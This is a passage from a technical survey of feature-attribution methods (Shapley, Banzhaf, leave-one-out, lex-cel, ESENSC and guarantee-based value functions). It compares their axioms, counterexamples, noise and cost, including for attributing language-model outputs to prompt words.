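Naudot, who was first author on the llmSHAP paper, later co-wrote *Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), a guide to such rules that compares leave-one-out, the Shapley value, the Banzhaf index and the Owen value. The Owen value divides credit between groups of features by the Shapley formula, then divides each group's credit among its members in a similar way. It isn't a semivalue, because its weights depend on the groups.

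Besides efficiency, symmetry and nullity, the guide covers four other principles:

- Anonymity: renaming the features doesn't change their scores.
- Success: unless v is zero everywhere, at least one feature gets a non-zero score.
- Counterfactuality: a feature's score is positive, zero or negative according to whether removing it from the full set lowers v, leaves it unchanged or raises it.
- Quantitative counterfactuality: the score equals the size of that change.

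A strictly monotone game is one in which every added feature raises v.

| Principle | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Banzhaf | Owen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | no | yes | no | yes |
| Symmetry | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Nullity | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Anonymity | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Success | if strictly monotone | if monotone | if monotone | if monotone |
| Counterfactuality | yes | if strictly monotone | if strictly monotone | if strictly monotone |
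| Quantitative counterfactuality | yes | no | no | no |

All four rules also satisfy additivity, which the guide's comparison leaves out. The guide's counterexamples are three-feature games in which some coalitions are worth 1 and the rest 0. The next table gives the scores of features 1, 2 and 3 in each game under three of the rules.

| Coalitions worth 1 | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|
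| {2}, {3} | 0, 0, 0 | −⅓, ⅙, ⅙ | −½, 0, 0 |
| {1}, {2, 3} | −1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| All except ∅ and N | −1, −1, −1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| All except ∅, {1} and N | −1, −1, −1 | −⅓, ⅙, ⅙ | −¼, ¼, ¼ |

Leave-one-out fails success in the game where only {2} and {3} are worth 1, because it never tests those coalitions. In the next two games, the Shapley and Banzhaf scores are all zero because rises and falls in v cancel, even though removing feature 1 would raise v from 0 to 1. In the last game, the Banzhaf scores sum to ¼ instead of 0.

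All of these games are non-monotone, but most of the same failures can occur in monotone games. For example, the Banzhaf index violates efficiency in the secret-holder game, and leave-one-out violates success in the game with two duplicate words. In the taxicab game, passenger 1 has a Shapley value of 1 although removing that passenger doesn't change the fare, so the Shapley value violates counterfactuality. The guarantee for strictly monotone games is also weak, since every score and every leave-one-out change is positive in those games.

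Leave-one-out is the only semivalue that satisfies counterfactuality. Suppose a semivalue gives positive weight wₖ to coalitions of some size k smaller than n − 1. In a game where feature i adds 1 to coalitions of that size and nothing to any others, feature i's score is wₖ, even though removing it from the full set changes nothing.

No attribution rule can satisfy both counterfactuality and efficiency. With two duplicate words, counterfactuality requires both scores to be zero, while efficiency requires them to sum to 1. An analyst has to choose between scores that predict the effect of deleting one word and scores that account for the whole output.

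Naudot and colleagues suggest leave-one-out for decisions about individual features, and the Shapley value or Banzhaf index for a broader picture of how features contribute. They also advise checking whether the top feature changes under another rule. This check is useful when the output is non-monotone, because a difference between two rules can reveal effects that averaging hides.

*FairFRESH* (2026) contains an example from a food recommendation system with five components. With five components, the Banzhaf index gives each coalition size at least 5/16 of the weight that the Shapley value gives it. If a component's average contribution is never negative at any size, its Banzhaf score must be at least 5/16 of its Shapley value. The fairness component had a Shapley value of 0.064, which would put its Banzhaf score at 0.020 or more, but the score was 0.007. Fairness must therefore have lowered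 the system's performance on average at some coalition size, although both its scores were positive.

*Seeing Through Distractions* (Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera, 2026) studies features that raise a model's score when little else is visible and lower it when most of the input is present. In a photograph of a stove, adding the fire to a context that already had a high stove score lowered that score by about 1.2, but the fire's Shapley value was 3.60. If a feature's average contribution falls steadily as the context grows, moving weight to larger contexts always lowers its attribution. Nagarajan and colleagues warn against moving all the weight, because that hides how the feature helps in smaller contexts. Their tests used images, but words can behave in the same way.

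### What efficiency was providing

If a rule is efficient, its scores sum to v(N) − v(∅), so an analyst can check the total with two model calls. A mismatch can indicate a coding error, missing coalitions or the wrong baseline. However, Sarpong and Commey point out that methods built to satisfy efficiency pass this check trivially. Other semivalues also have a predictable total, but it depends on the average value of coalitions of every size, so it can't be calculated from the full and empty prompts alone.

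Efficiency also puts scores from different prompts on a common scale. Suppose an answer needs every word of the prompt, so v is 1 for the full text and 0 otherwise. Without efficiency, the total score depends on the rule and the number of words.

| Words in the prompt | Shapley total | Banzhaf total | Leave-one-out total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.31 | 5 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.02 | 10 |

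The output rises from 0 to 1 in every case, so a Banzhaf score of 0.002 in the ten-word prompt means the same as 0.5 in the two-word prompt. A component's share of the total can also differ between Shapley and Banzhaf. In the food recommendation system, the component for what a household already had in its pantry received 40% of the Shapley total of 0.616 and 51% of the Banzhaf total of 0.378.

Rescaling or shifting the scores so that they sum to the right total doesn't recover all four axioms, because by the uniqueness theorem only the Shapley value satisfies them all. Rescaling breaks additivity, since the scaling factor differs from game to game, and no factor works if the original scores sum to zero. Adding the same correction to every score breaks nullity instead, as it did for SyntaxShap.

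Efficiency fixes both the scale of the scores and the weights on coalition sizes. Dropping it allows other weights, which can change the order of the scores. Kwon and Zou defend dropping it by arguing that multiplying all the scores by a constant leaves their order unchanged, which is true but addresses only the scale.

### Matching the weights to the purpose

An analyst deciding whether to delete one word from a finished prompt should use that word's leave-one-out score, which is the effect of deleting it. To choose a single word to keep, the analyst should score each word as the only one in the prompt. Either method takes about one model call per word, and *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how few calls are enough to approximate all the leave-one-out scores. The Shapley value is better for dividing the output among the words or comparing prompts of different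 lengths.

The Banzhaf index is useful when the values are noisy, because weighting all coalitions equally gives the least noise of any semivalue. If each coalition has one stored answer with a standard deviation of 0.05, as in the llmSHAP calculations, a Banzhaf score for ten features has a standard deviation of 0.003, compared with 0.011 for the Shapley value and 0.071 for leave-one-out. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey, reports that when used to score training data, the Banzhaf index also identified mislabelled examples better than Shapley values did. However, lower noise doesn't make prompts with half their features deleted more relevant to the full prompt.

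No fixed weights are reliable for keeping a set of several words, and tuning the weights is worthwhile if the measure matches the goal. When Kwon and Zou tuned the weights on the fraud data, estimating the contributions took 20.7 seconds per prediction and choosing the weights added only 0.18 seconds. But they had trained a small neural network to estimate v, so testing each ranking took almost no time.

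Each untested set of top words requires another call to the language model. For twenty words, 13 rankings require at most 247 of these calls, while estimating the contributions from 100 random orderings takes about 2,000. The calls will probably take up most of the running time, as evaluating v did in the timing tests of *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*.

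## Replacing additivity: ranking features by the best subsets they belong to

Semivalues give up efficiency but keep additivity. In *Social Ranking for Feature Selection*, Gourvès, Moretti and Tamby (2025) instead blame additivity for the bad selections that Fryer and colleagues found. They propose using lexicographic excellence, or lex-cel, which ranks the members of a group by how well its subgroups do. Bernardi, Lucchetti and Moretti introduced this rule in *Ranking objects from a preference relation over their subsets* (2019). Lex-cel ranks features without scoring them, so the efficiency axiom doesn't apply.

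### Counting appearances in the best coalitions

The analyst first sorts all the non-empty coalitions by value. Coalitions with equal values form a class, and the classes run from the best, Σ₁, to the worst, Σₘ. For each feature i, the analyst counts how many coalitions in each class contain it, which gives a list θ(i) = (i₁, i₂, …, iₘ). To compare two features, the analyst finds the first class where their counts differ. The feature with the higher count there ranks higher, regardless of the counts in later classes.

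In the secret-holder game, feature 1 is worthless alone but raises the value of either other feature from 7 to 10. The game has three classes.

| Value | Coalitions | Count for 1 | Count for 2 | Count for 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {1, 2, 3} | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 7 | {2}, {3}, {2, 3} | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | {1} | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Feature 1 ranks first, and the other two tie. Keeping the top two features gives 10, while the top two in the Shapley ranking give 7. Keeping only one feature does worse, because feature 1 alone is worth nothing.

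Lex-cel also gives the ranking that Fryer and colleagues wanted in both Markov boundary experiments. In the first, R² reaches its maximum of 0.75 with the three X features, with or without Z. Each X belongs to both of those sets and Z to only one, so Z ranks last. In the second, C ranks below A and B for the same reason. But Z and C were the best single features in their experiments. Lex-cel therefore suits an analyst who wants the best performance without unnecessary features, but not one who can use only one or two features.

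### The four axioms and the uniqueness theorem

Lex-cel is the only ranking rule that satisfies four axioms. Below, S and T stand for sets that contain neither i nor j.

- Symmetry: interchangeable features tie.
- Strict desirability: if v(S ∪ {i}) ≥ v(S ∪ {j}) for every S, and the inequality is strict at least once, then i ranks above j.
- Coalitional anonymity: the order of i and j depends only on where the coalitions containing exactly one of them stand, not on the size of those coalitions or their other members. Formally, let π be a one-to-one rearrangement of the sets S. If v(S ∪ {i}) ≥ v(T ∪ {j}) holds exactly when v′(π(S) ∪ {i}) ≥ v′(T ∪ {j}) does, for all S and T, then i and j have the same order in v and v′.
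- Independence from the worst set: if i ranks strictly above j, it still does after the worst class Σₘ splits into several classes, provided the better classes stay as they were.

The Shapley value satisfies the first two axioms. Strict desirability strengthens Chen and Guo's pairwise monotonicity and holds for the same reason. The disagreement is over the last two.

The theorem comes from Aleandri, Fritz and Moretti (2024), in *Desirability and social rankings*, who prove it for rankings of coalitions. Gourvès and colleagues carry it over to value functions. Suppose i has the higher count in the first class where i and j differ, Σₛ. This can't be the last class, because every feature belongs to the same number of coalitions overall. The proof then goes as follows:

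1. Merge all the classes below Σₛ into one.
2. Rearrange the coalitions that contain i but not j so that S ∪ {i} and S ∪ {j} are in the same class wherever possible. In the remaining cases S ∪ {i} is in Σₛ and S ∪ {j} is in the merged class, so strict desirability puts i above j.
3. Undo the rearrangement. By coalitional anonymity, i stays above j.
4. Split the merged class again. By independence from the worst set, i still stays above j.

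If the counts agree in every class, the same rearrangement makes i and j interchangeable, and symmetry makes them tie.

The rearrangement isn't necessary in the secret-holder game. Merging the classes worth 7 and 0 leaves the three best coalitions worth 10 and all the others worth 0. Feature 1 is then strictly more desirable than feature 2, and the Shapley value also ranks it first. Raising {2}, {3} and {2, 3} back to 7 reverses the Shapley ranking, which independence from the worst set forbids.

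That axiom is much stronger than its name suggests. Gourvès and colleagues describe it in slides from January 2025 as ignoring changes to the coalitions with the smallest performance. In step 1, this "worst" class contains every coalition below the first class that separates the two features. Here that means four of the seven coalitions, including three that reach 70% of the best value.

Coalitional anonymity is also debatable for selection, because people select features to have fewer of them, and lex-cel gives {1, 2} and {1, 2, 3} equal weight when both are worth 10. According to the slides, a coalition's size shouldn't matter if nobody has fixed the number of features in advance.

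Aleandri and colleagues characterise several other rules that satisfy symmetry and strict desirability. These two axioms leave much of the ranking undetermined, as the secret-holder game shows.

| Rule | What it compares | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Lex-cel | Appearances in the best class, then the next best | 1, then 2 and 3 |
| L⁽¹⁾ | The same, but counting the smaller coalitions in each class first | 1, then 2 and 3 |
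| Dual-lex | Appearances in the worst class, where fewer is better, then the next worst | 2 and 3, then 1 |
| CP-majority | The number of sets S to which i is a better addition than j, and the reverse | All tie |

Dual-lex differs from lex-cel in one axiom, independence from the best set, which preserves a strict ranking when the best class splits. Aleandri and colleagues describe this as a choice between rewarding excellence and punishing mediocrity. Dual-lex gives the right answer in this game for someone choosing a single feature. CP-majority can also produce cycles, ranking a above b, b above c and c above a.

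### Is additivity to blame?

The slides split the secret-holder game into two games that add up to it. In one, a coalition is worth 3 if it contains feature 1 and at least one other feature. In the other, a coalition is worth 7 if it contains feature 2 or feature 3.

| Game | Shapley values of 1, 2, 3 | Lex-cel ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 3 for feature 1 with another | 2, ½, ½ | 1, then 2 and 3 |
| 7 for feature 2 or 3 | 0, 3½, 3½ | 2 and 3, then 1 |
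| Sum | 2, 4, 4 | 1, then 2 and 3 |

Feature 1 is critical in the first game and useless in the second. Gourvès and colleagues see "no compelling reason" to combine such opposite roles linearly, and advise against using the Shapley value or any other additive method when the aim is to avoid redundant features.

The example does show how additivity affects the ranking. If we replace 3 and 7 with any positive amounts a and b, feature 1 gets a Shapley value of 2a/3 and each of the others gets a/6 + b/2, so feature 1 ranks first only if a is larger than b. Lex-cel ranks it first for any positive a and b. That is the right ranking for choosing a pair, since the best pair always includes feature 1.

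However, the bad ranking comes from additivity together with the Shapley weights on small coalitions, not from additivity alone. Leave-one-out scores are also additive, and they put feature 1 first in this game.

Lex-cel ignores amounts, which also has a drawback. With a = 0.01 and b = 7, the best coalitions are worth 7.01, and feature 1 ranks first even though it never adds more than 0.01. Someone who then keeps only the top-ranked feature gets 0 instead of 7.

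Lex-cel does not always avoid redundancy either. Suppose a prompt states two facts twice each, and a subset of its sentences scores 1 for including the first fact at least once, plus 0.5 for including the second. All four sentences appear equally often in the best class of subsets, and the next class contains only copies of the first fact. Lex-cel therefore ranks both copies of the first fact on top. Keeping those two sentences gives 1, while keeping one copy of each fact would give 1.5. The Shapley value produces the same ranking, with scores of ½ for each copy of the first fact and ¼ for each copy of the second.

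### When adding a feature can lower the output

If no two coalitions have the same value, the best class contains a single coalition. Features in that coalition have a count of 1 in this class and all others have 0, so the coalition's features rank above the rest, whether or not v is monotone. An analyst who keeps as many top-ranked features as the best coalition contains will therefore keep that coalition, which the Shapley value doesn't guarantee.

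This guarantee doesn't hold for other numbers of features. If {a, b} is worth 10, c alone is worth 9, and a and b are worth almost nothing separately, c still ranks last. The ranking also doesn't show where to stop, although the analyst can find that in the values.

Ties can also make an irrelevant feature rank first. Suppose a prompt contains three passages, a, b and c, that contradict one another, plus an irrelevant passage d. The model answers correctly (v = 1) only if it is given exactly one of a, b and c. The best class then contains {a}, {b}, {c} and the same three sets with d added. Passage d ranks first because it appears in three of these six coalitions, while each of the others appears in two. The Shapley value doesn't help much either, since it gives all four passages zero. A method that searches for the best coalition could leave d out, in line with the counterpart of nullity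 that Covert and colleagues describe.

This can't happen in a monotone game, where strict desirability ranks every feature that has some effect above any that has none. L⁽¹⁾ also avoids it here, because it compares single passages first and d alone isn't in the best class.

#### A shortcut that needs monotonicity

Exact lex-cel requires computing v for every coalition. To save time, Gourvès and colleagues also rank features by leave-one-out scores. They prove that this gives the lex-cel ranking if v is monotone and the coalitions missing exactly one feature all have different values.

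Suppose removing i lowers the value more than removing j does, so that v(N without j) is higher than v(N without i). Any coalition that contains j but not i is a subset of N without i, so in a monotone game it can't be worth more than that set. The best coalition that contains exactly one of the two features is therefore N without j, which contains i.

The argument fails once a small coalition can beat a large one. In the following game v(∅) is 0.

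| Coalition | {a} | {b, c} | {a, b, c} | {a, c} | {c} | {a, b} | {b} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v | 10 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Lex-cel ranks a first, then c, then b. The leave-one-out scores are −1 for a, 1 for b and 3 for c, so the shortcut puts a last, even though a alone is the best coalition. The Shapley values are 3.33, −0.17 and 1.83, which in this example give the same order as lex-cel. For language models, the shortcut is therefore least reliable in the cases where exact lex-cel is attractive.

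#### Noise and cost

Lex-cel is also sensitive to noise, because its first comparison depends on the highest value alone. If ten features make no difference and we measure each coalition once with a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest of the 1,023 values will be about 0.16 above the true one by chance, and the features in that coalition will rank first. A Shapley score is much steadier because it averages over all the coalitions. Treating close values as ties would help, but the ranking would then depend on the cutoffs the analyst chooses.

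Small errors do less harm in the secret-holder game. Feature 1 belongs to all three of the best coalitions, so it stays first whichever of them scores highest, and noise only breaks the tie between the other two features.

Fryer and colleagues object that the coalition values needed to compute exact Shapley values already reveal the best subset. The same objection applies to exact lex-cel. Sampling helps less with lex-cel than with Shapley values, because a random sample of 100 of the 1,023 coalitions includes the best one only about 10% of the time. Gourvès and colleagues hope to develop procedures that build the ranking step by step and skip uninformative coalitions.

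### What the experiments show

Gourvès and colleagues compared their selection method, LeXAI, with SHAP on public tabular datasets. For each data point, they ranked the features by both methods. They then held the top k features fixed, altered the others in 1,000 ways and measured how well the model still predicted. LeXAI did better in the vast majority of the experiments, especially on regression tasks and for larger k. For small k it was at least as good as SHAP.

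The slides define v(S) as minus the total change in the model's predictions when the features outside S vary. The test therefore scores methods on something close to the quantity LeXAI uses to rank features. LeXAI also used every coalition, while SHAP estimated its scores from a sample, so some of LeXAI's advantage may come from the extra information.

With this value function, the full set always has a value of 0 and no coalition can score higher. The experiments therefore never cover the case where leaving features out improves on the full set. With a language model, no coalition would score higher than the full prompt either if v measured each answer's similarity to the full prompt's answer, as in llmSHAP.

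The slides give running times without stating the unit, which is presumably seconds.

| Dataset | Features | Data points | LeXAI | Shortcut | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raisin | 7 | 900 | 4.7 | 0.6 | 59.0 |
| Rice | 7 | 3,810 | 19.5 | 2.3 | 250.0 |
| Concrete | 8 | 1,030 | 10.4 | 0.7 | 90.8 |
| Abalone | 8 | 4,177 | 42.9 | 2.9 | 482.3 |
| Tic Tac Toe | 9 | 957 | 19.9 | 0.7 | 137.8 |
| Flare | 12 | 322 | 49.1 | 0.2 | 247.1 |
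| Bike | 13 | 731 | 287.0 | 0.7 | 587.1 |
| Cervical | 15 | 858 | 1,325.0 | 1.0 | 707.8 |

LeXAI was about twelve times as fast as SHAP with seven features, twice as fast with thirteen and half as fast with fifteen. The shortcut was much faster than both, and it selected features better than SHAP but not as well as LeXAI.

That last result undercuts the case against additivity. The shortcut gives each feature its leave-one-out score Mᵢ plus an equal share of whatever is missing from the total:

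Mᵢ + (1/n) × [ v(N) − Σ Mⱼ ]

This is a weighted sum of values with the same weights in every game, so it is additive. It is also symmetric and, if v(∅) = 0, efficient. In the secret-holder game it gives 5⅓, 2⅓ and 2⅓, which sum to 10. But the equal share makes it fail nullity, as the same kind of correction did for SyntaxShap.

### ESENSC: few model calls, with efficiency and nullity

Game theorists call the shortcut's formula the egalitarian nonseparable contribution, or ENSC. *ESENSC* (Hiraki, Kongo and colleagues, 2026) combines it with a rule called equal surplus (ES), which starts from each feature's effect on its own, and fixes the failure of nullity. The method is meant as a substitute for SHAP that needs less computation, not as a way to select features.

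The first step averages a feature's effect alone and its leave-one-out score:

bᵢ = ½ × [ v({i}) − v(∅) + v(N) − v(N without i) ]

A feature is "active" if at least one of those two effects is nonzero. Inactive features score zero. Each active feature scores bᵢ plus an equal share of the difference between v(N) − v(∅) and the sum of the b's. Scoring twenty words takes only 42 values of v.

Hiraki and colleagues prove that for four or more features, ESENSC is the only rule that satisfies five axioms. It applies to games with at least one active feature.

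- Efficiency and nullity, as for the Shapley value.
- Restricted differential marginality: if v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) is the same in two games for every S, the difference between the scores of i and j is also the same. This applies only if i and j are active in both games and the set of active features doesn't change.
- Pairwise interaction splitting: if features interact only in pairs, each pair shares its interaction equally.
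- Information parsimony: the scores depend on the values of at most 2n + 2 coalitions.

The Shapley value satisfies all of these except the last, which concerns the amount of computation rather than what makes a good explanation. The other four already require the empty set, the full set, every set of one feature and every set missing one feature to matter. These are 2n + 2 coalitions, so the limit rules out using any others.

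ESENSC treats interchangeable features equally, so by Shapley's theorem it cannot be additive. Suppose three words add 1 to the output only when all three are present, and a fourth word always adds 1. If these are scored as separate games, ESENSC gives ⅓ to each of the three words and 1 to the fourth. In the combined game, it gives each of the three 0.375 and the fourth 0.875. The fourth word doesn't interact with any other word, but it is active in the combined game and so shares the correction for the other three.

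Noise makes this worse. ESENSC gives the fourth word exactly zero if it has no effect, but −0.124 if it adds just 0.001. Because a language model's outputs fluctuate, almost every word will look active, so nullity will rarely prevent this error, and averaging more answers won't remove it as long as some noise remains.

A feature can have a negative ESENSC score even if adding it never lowers the output. In one of Hiraki and colleagues' examples, v is monotone and feature 1 adds 0.1 to every coalition except the set of the other three features, to which it adds nothing. ESENSC gives feature 1 a score of −0.05, while its Shapley value is 0.075.

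#### Agreement with SHAP, and selection

Hiraki and colleagues tested how closely ESENSC matches exact SHAP scores, using neural networks and tree-based models on data about Californian house prices and credit risk. They could compute exact scores for up to 16 features. ESENSC stayed close to these scores in size and ranking, and often did better than the usual sampling methods. The housing data has only eight real features, and the rest were random noise. The noise probably makes agreement easier, but the results were similar on the credit data, which had no added noise.

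The match is exact whenever features interact only in pairs. When all features are active, the differences come from interactions among groups of three or more features, excluding the group that contains them all. Hiraki and colleagues acknowledge that their rule may miss effects in middle-sized coalitions, and they leave non-tabular data for later work. Such interactions may well be more common among the words in a sentence than among the features in house-price data.

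None of these tests measured feature selection. Because ESENSC agrees closely with SHAP, it will usually select the same features, including the wrong ones. In the secret-holder game, every feature is active, and the scores are again 2, 4 and 4.

ESENSC can do worse when some features are inactive. In the first of the two games from the slides, feature 1 needs either feature 2 or feature 3. Features 2 and 3 have no effect alone, and removing one changes nothing if the other is present. ESENSC gives 3 to feature 1 and zero to the other two. Someone who keeps only the features with non-zero scores keeps just feature 1, which is worth nothing by itself.

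The two effects that ESENSC averages are more useful for feature selection when examined separately. In the secret-holder game, the leave-one-out scores show that either feature 2 or feature 3 can be removed, and the effects of single features show that feature 1 is worth keeping only alongside other features.

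## Scores built on guaranteed predictions: the proposals of Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé

Lex-cel and ESENSC change how coalition values become rankings or scores. Joao Marques-Silva, Xuanxiang Huang and Olivier Létoffé, who apply formal logic to machine learning, keep the Shapley formula and change the value function. The main function they propose is always monotone, so rises and falls can't cancel.

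### Abductive explanations and relevant features

A set of features is sufficient for a model's prediction on a given input if every input with the same values for those features gets the same prediction. An abductive explanation is a minimal sufficient set, so the prediction is no longer guaranteed if any feature is removed from the set. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, and irrelevant otherwise.

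Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores*, give a small classifier with two binary features and three classes.

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The input to explain is the last row. Fixing feature 1 guarantees class 1, but fixing feature 2 doesn't, because the second row gives class 2. The only abductive explanation is {1}, so feature 1 is relevant and feature 2 is irrelevant.

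Baseline Shapley, the method behind Chen and Guo's neutral replacements, reverses this. With zeros as the baseline, v(∅) = 0, v({1}) = 1, v({2}) = 2 and v(N) = 1, so

φ(1) = ½ × [(1 − 0) + (1 − 2)] = 0

φ(2) = ½ × [(2 − 0) + (1 − 1)] = 1

The scores sum to 1, as efficiency requires, but all the credit goes to the irrelevant feature. Feature 1 scores zero because it raises v by 1 on its own and lowers v by 1 when feature 2 is present.

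The example also relies on treating class labels as quantities. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé point out in *The Explanation Game – Rekindled* (2025) that an average of categorical classes has no clear meaning. In a three-feature example from *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026), the only relevant feature has a SHAP score of 0, and the two irrelevant ones have 0.083 and −0.5. In an otherwise identical classifier with classes 2 and 3 instead of 4 and 7, from *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Marques-Silva, 2026), the relevant feature's score is 0.278. This objection doesn't affect methods that explain a class probability, which include most methods for language models.

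### Is cancellation to blame?

Yes-or-no classifiers avoid the labelling problem, but the scores can still conflict with relevance. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, give an example with four binary features. The table condenses the classifier's 16-row truth table.

| Features 2, 3 and 4 | Output if feature 1 is 0 | Output if feature 1 is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| All 0 | 0 | 0 |
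| Exactly one is 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Two or three are 1 | 0 | 0 |

All four input features are 0, and the output is 0. Features 2, 3 and 4 form the only minimal set whose fixed values guarantee that output, so feature 1 is irrelevant. SHAP's value function v is the average output over all inputs that share the fixed values. Features 2, 3 and 4 are interchangeable, so v depends only on how many of them are fixed and whether feature 1 is fixed.

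| Number of features 2–4 fixed | v without feature 1 | v with feature 1 | Contribution of feature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Shapley value weights the four rows equally, so feature 1 gets 11/64, or 0.172. The scores must sum to 0 − 3/16, so each of the other three features gets −0.120. The irrelevant feature therefore has the score with the largest magnitude.

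Feature 1, the irrelevant feature, never lowers v, so nothing cancels in its score. The relevant features raise v in some cases and lower it in others, which shrinks their scores. If we average the absolute sizes of the contributions instead, all four features get the same score, 0.172. Cancellation therefore puts feature 1 ahead of the relevant features here, but without it feature 1 would still tie with them.

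An irrelevant feature can also outrank a relevant one when v is monotone. Suppose a model outputs 1 if features 1 and 2 are both 1, or if both are 0 and feature 3 is 1. For an input of three 1s, the only abductive explanation is {1, 2}, so feature 3 is irrelevant. SHAP's v is 3/8 with no features fixed, 1 when features 1 and 2 are both fixed, and 1/2 otherwise. Fixing more features never lowers v, yet feature 3 scores 1/24. Now add a fourth feature with 20 equally likely values, one of which (not the input's own) forces the output to 0. The value function is still monotone and the new feature is relevant, but it scores 0.032, while feature 3 scores 0.040.

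By contrast, a relevant feature in a yes-or-no classifier can have a SHAP score of zero only if v is non-monotone. Adding the feature to the rest of its abductive explanation turns an uncertain average into the exact output, so at least one of its contributions is nonzero. For the score to be zero, other contributions must have the opposite sign and cancel it.

#### How often the failures occur

Marques-Silva and Huang checked every non-constant yes-or-no function of four binary features, 65,534 in all. Their percentages are the share of functions for which the failure occurs on at least one of the 16 inputs. Dividing their case counts by the total number of inputs gives much lower rates for all but the first failure.

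| Failure | Share of functions | Share of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a nonzero score | 99.7% | 74.6% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.7% | 10.0% |
| A relevant feature scores zero | 11.9% | 4.1% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks all the others | 1.9% | 0.2% |

These rates give every possible truth table equal weight, and most truth tables look nothing like a trained model. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) proves that such functions exist for any larger number of features, but that proof doesn't show how common they are in practice.

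### Changing the value function

In 2023, Marques-Silva and Huang concluded that Shapley values for explainability were "fundamentally flawed". By 2025, Létoffé and colleagues attributed the flaws only to the usual value functions. They propose setting v(S) to 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction, and to 0 otherwise.

This function is monotone because fixing more features can't remove a guarantee. By the converse of nullity, which holds for monotone games, a feature scores zero only if it never changes v. A relevant feature changes v when it is added to the rest of an abductive explanation that contains it. An irrelevant feature never changes v, because if adding it made an insufficient set sufficient, some minimal sufficient set would have to contain it. So a feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant.

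In the two-feature classifier, the scores become 1 for feature 1 and 0 for feature 2. In the four-feature classifier, feature 1 gets 0 and the other three get ⅓ each.

Létoffé and colleagues also consider other value functions, and the property doesn't hold for all of them.

| v(S) | As features join | Zero exactly when irrelevant? |
|---|---|---|
| Average output with S fixed, as in SHAP | can rise or fall | no |
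| Output with all other features at a baseline | can rise or fall | no |
| Share of inputs with the same prediction when S is fixed | can rise or fall | no |
| 1 if fixing S guarantees the prediction | never falls | yes |
| 1 if changing only features in S can change the prediction | never falls | yes |
| 1 if fixing S does not guarantee the prediction | never rises | yes |

The third function removes the dependence on class numbers. But for yes-or-no classifiers, it equals the original output's average or 1 minus that average, so the SHAP scores can change sign but not size. The last function is non-monotone but still has the property, because none of a feature's contributions is positive and so they can't cancel. It gives the same scores as the guarantee function, with the signs reversed.

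The new scores still satisfy all four Shapley axioms. However, every guarantee game is a monotone simple game, and Dubey found that the Shapley value is not the only value that satisfies the axioms within that class.

Efficiency also becomes less informative because the scores sum to 1 for every prediction that isn't guaranteed in advance, whether the model gave its chosen class a probability of 51% or 99%.

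The guarantee also makes the scores harder to compute. Létoffé and colleagues prove that the new scores are NP-hard to compute for a family of logical circuits whose ordinary SHAP scores take polynomial time, so no efficient general method is known.

### Counting the inputs that a set rules out

The guarantee function gives the same value to a set of features that almost guarantees the prediction as to one that barely constrains it. In *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*, Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025) propose a finer measure called AxFi. It uses contrastive explanations, which are minimal sets of features where changing the values can change the prediction. Every abductive explanation contains at least one feature from each contrastive explanation.

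In the paper's example, an input with three features has three contrastive explanations, one for each pair of features. Changing features 1 and 2 gives one input with a different prediction, changing 1 and 3 gives four, and changing 2 and 3 gives two. Fixing either feature in a pair rules out that pair's inputs. The value v(S) of a set S of fixed features is the number of inputs it rules out, divided by the number of contrastive explanations. Fixing more features never rules out fewer inputs, so v is monotone.

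By additivity, the Shapley version splits each count equally among the members of its set:

φ(1) = ⅓ × (½ + 4/2) = 5/6

φ(2) = ⅓ × (½ + 2/2) = 1/2

φ(3) = ⅓ × (4/2 + 2/2) = 1

The scores sum to 7/3, the value of the full set. Any two of these features guarantee the prediction, so the simpler guarantee function gives each of them ⅓. AxFi also shows that feature 3 helps rule out more changes than the others.

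Huang and colleagues discuss several properties beyond the four Shapley axioms:

- Consistency with relevancy: a feature has a nonzero score exactly when it is relevant.
- Minimal monotonicity for contrastive explanations: if every contrastive explanation that contains i also contains j, then i scores no higher than j.
- Relaxed efficiency, or γ-efficiency: the scores sum to a quantity γ that need not be the value of the full set.
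- Independence from the model's output: renaming the classes doesn't change the scores.

They prove the first three for both the Shapley and Banzhaf versions of AxFi. The Banzhaf version fails ordinary efficiency, as Banzhaf scores generally do. In the paper's formula for this version, γ is the sum of the scores, so relaxed efficiency does not constrain them.

Minimal monotonicity also has a counterpart for abductive explanations. AxFi can violate it, so AxFi gives more detail but lacks a property that someone looking for guarantees might want. Suppose changing feature 1 alone gives one input with a different prediction, and changing features 2 and 3 together gives four. The abductive explanations are {1, 2} and {1, 3}. Feature 1 is in both, but AxFi gives it only ½ × 1 = ½, while features 2 and 3 get ½ × 4/2 = 1 each. The guarantee function gives the three features ⅔, ⅙ and ⅙, and it satisfies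 both versions of minimal monotonicity.

### What the experiments measured

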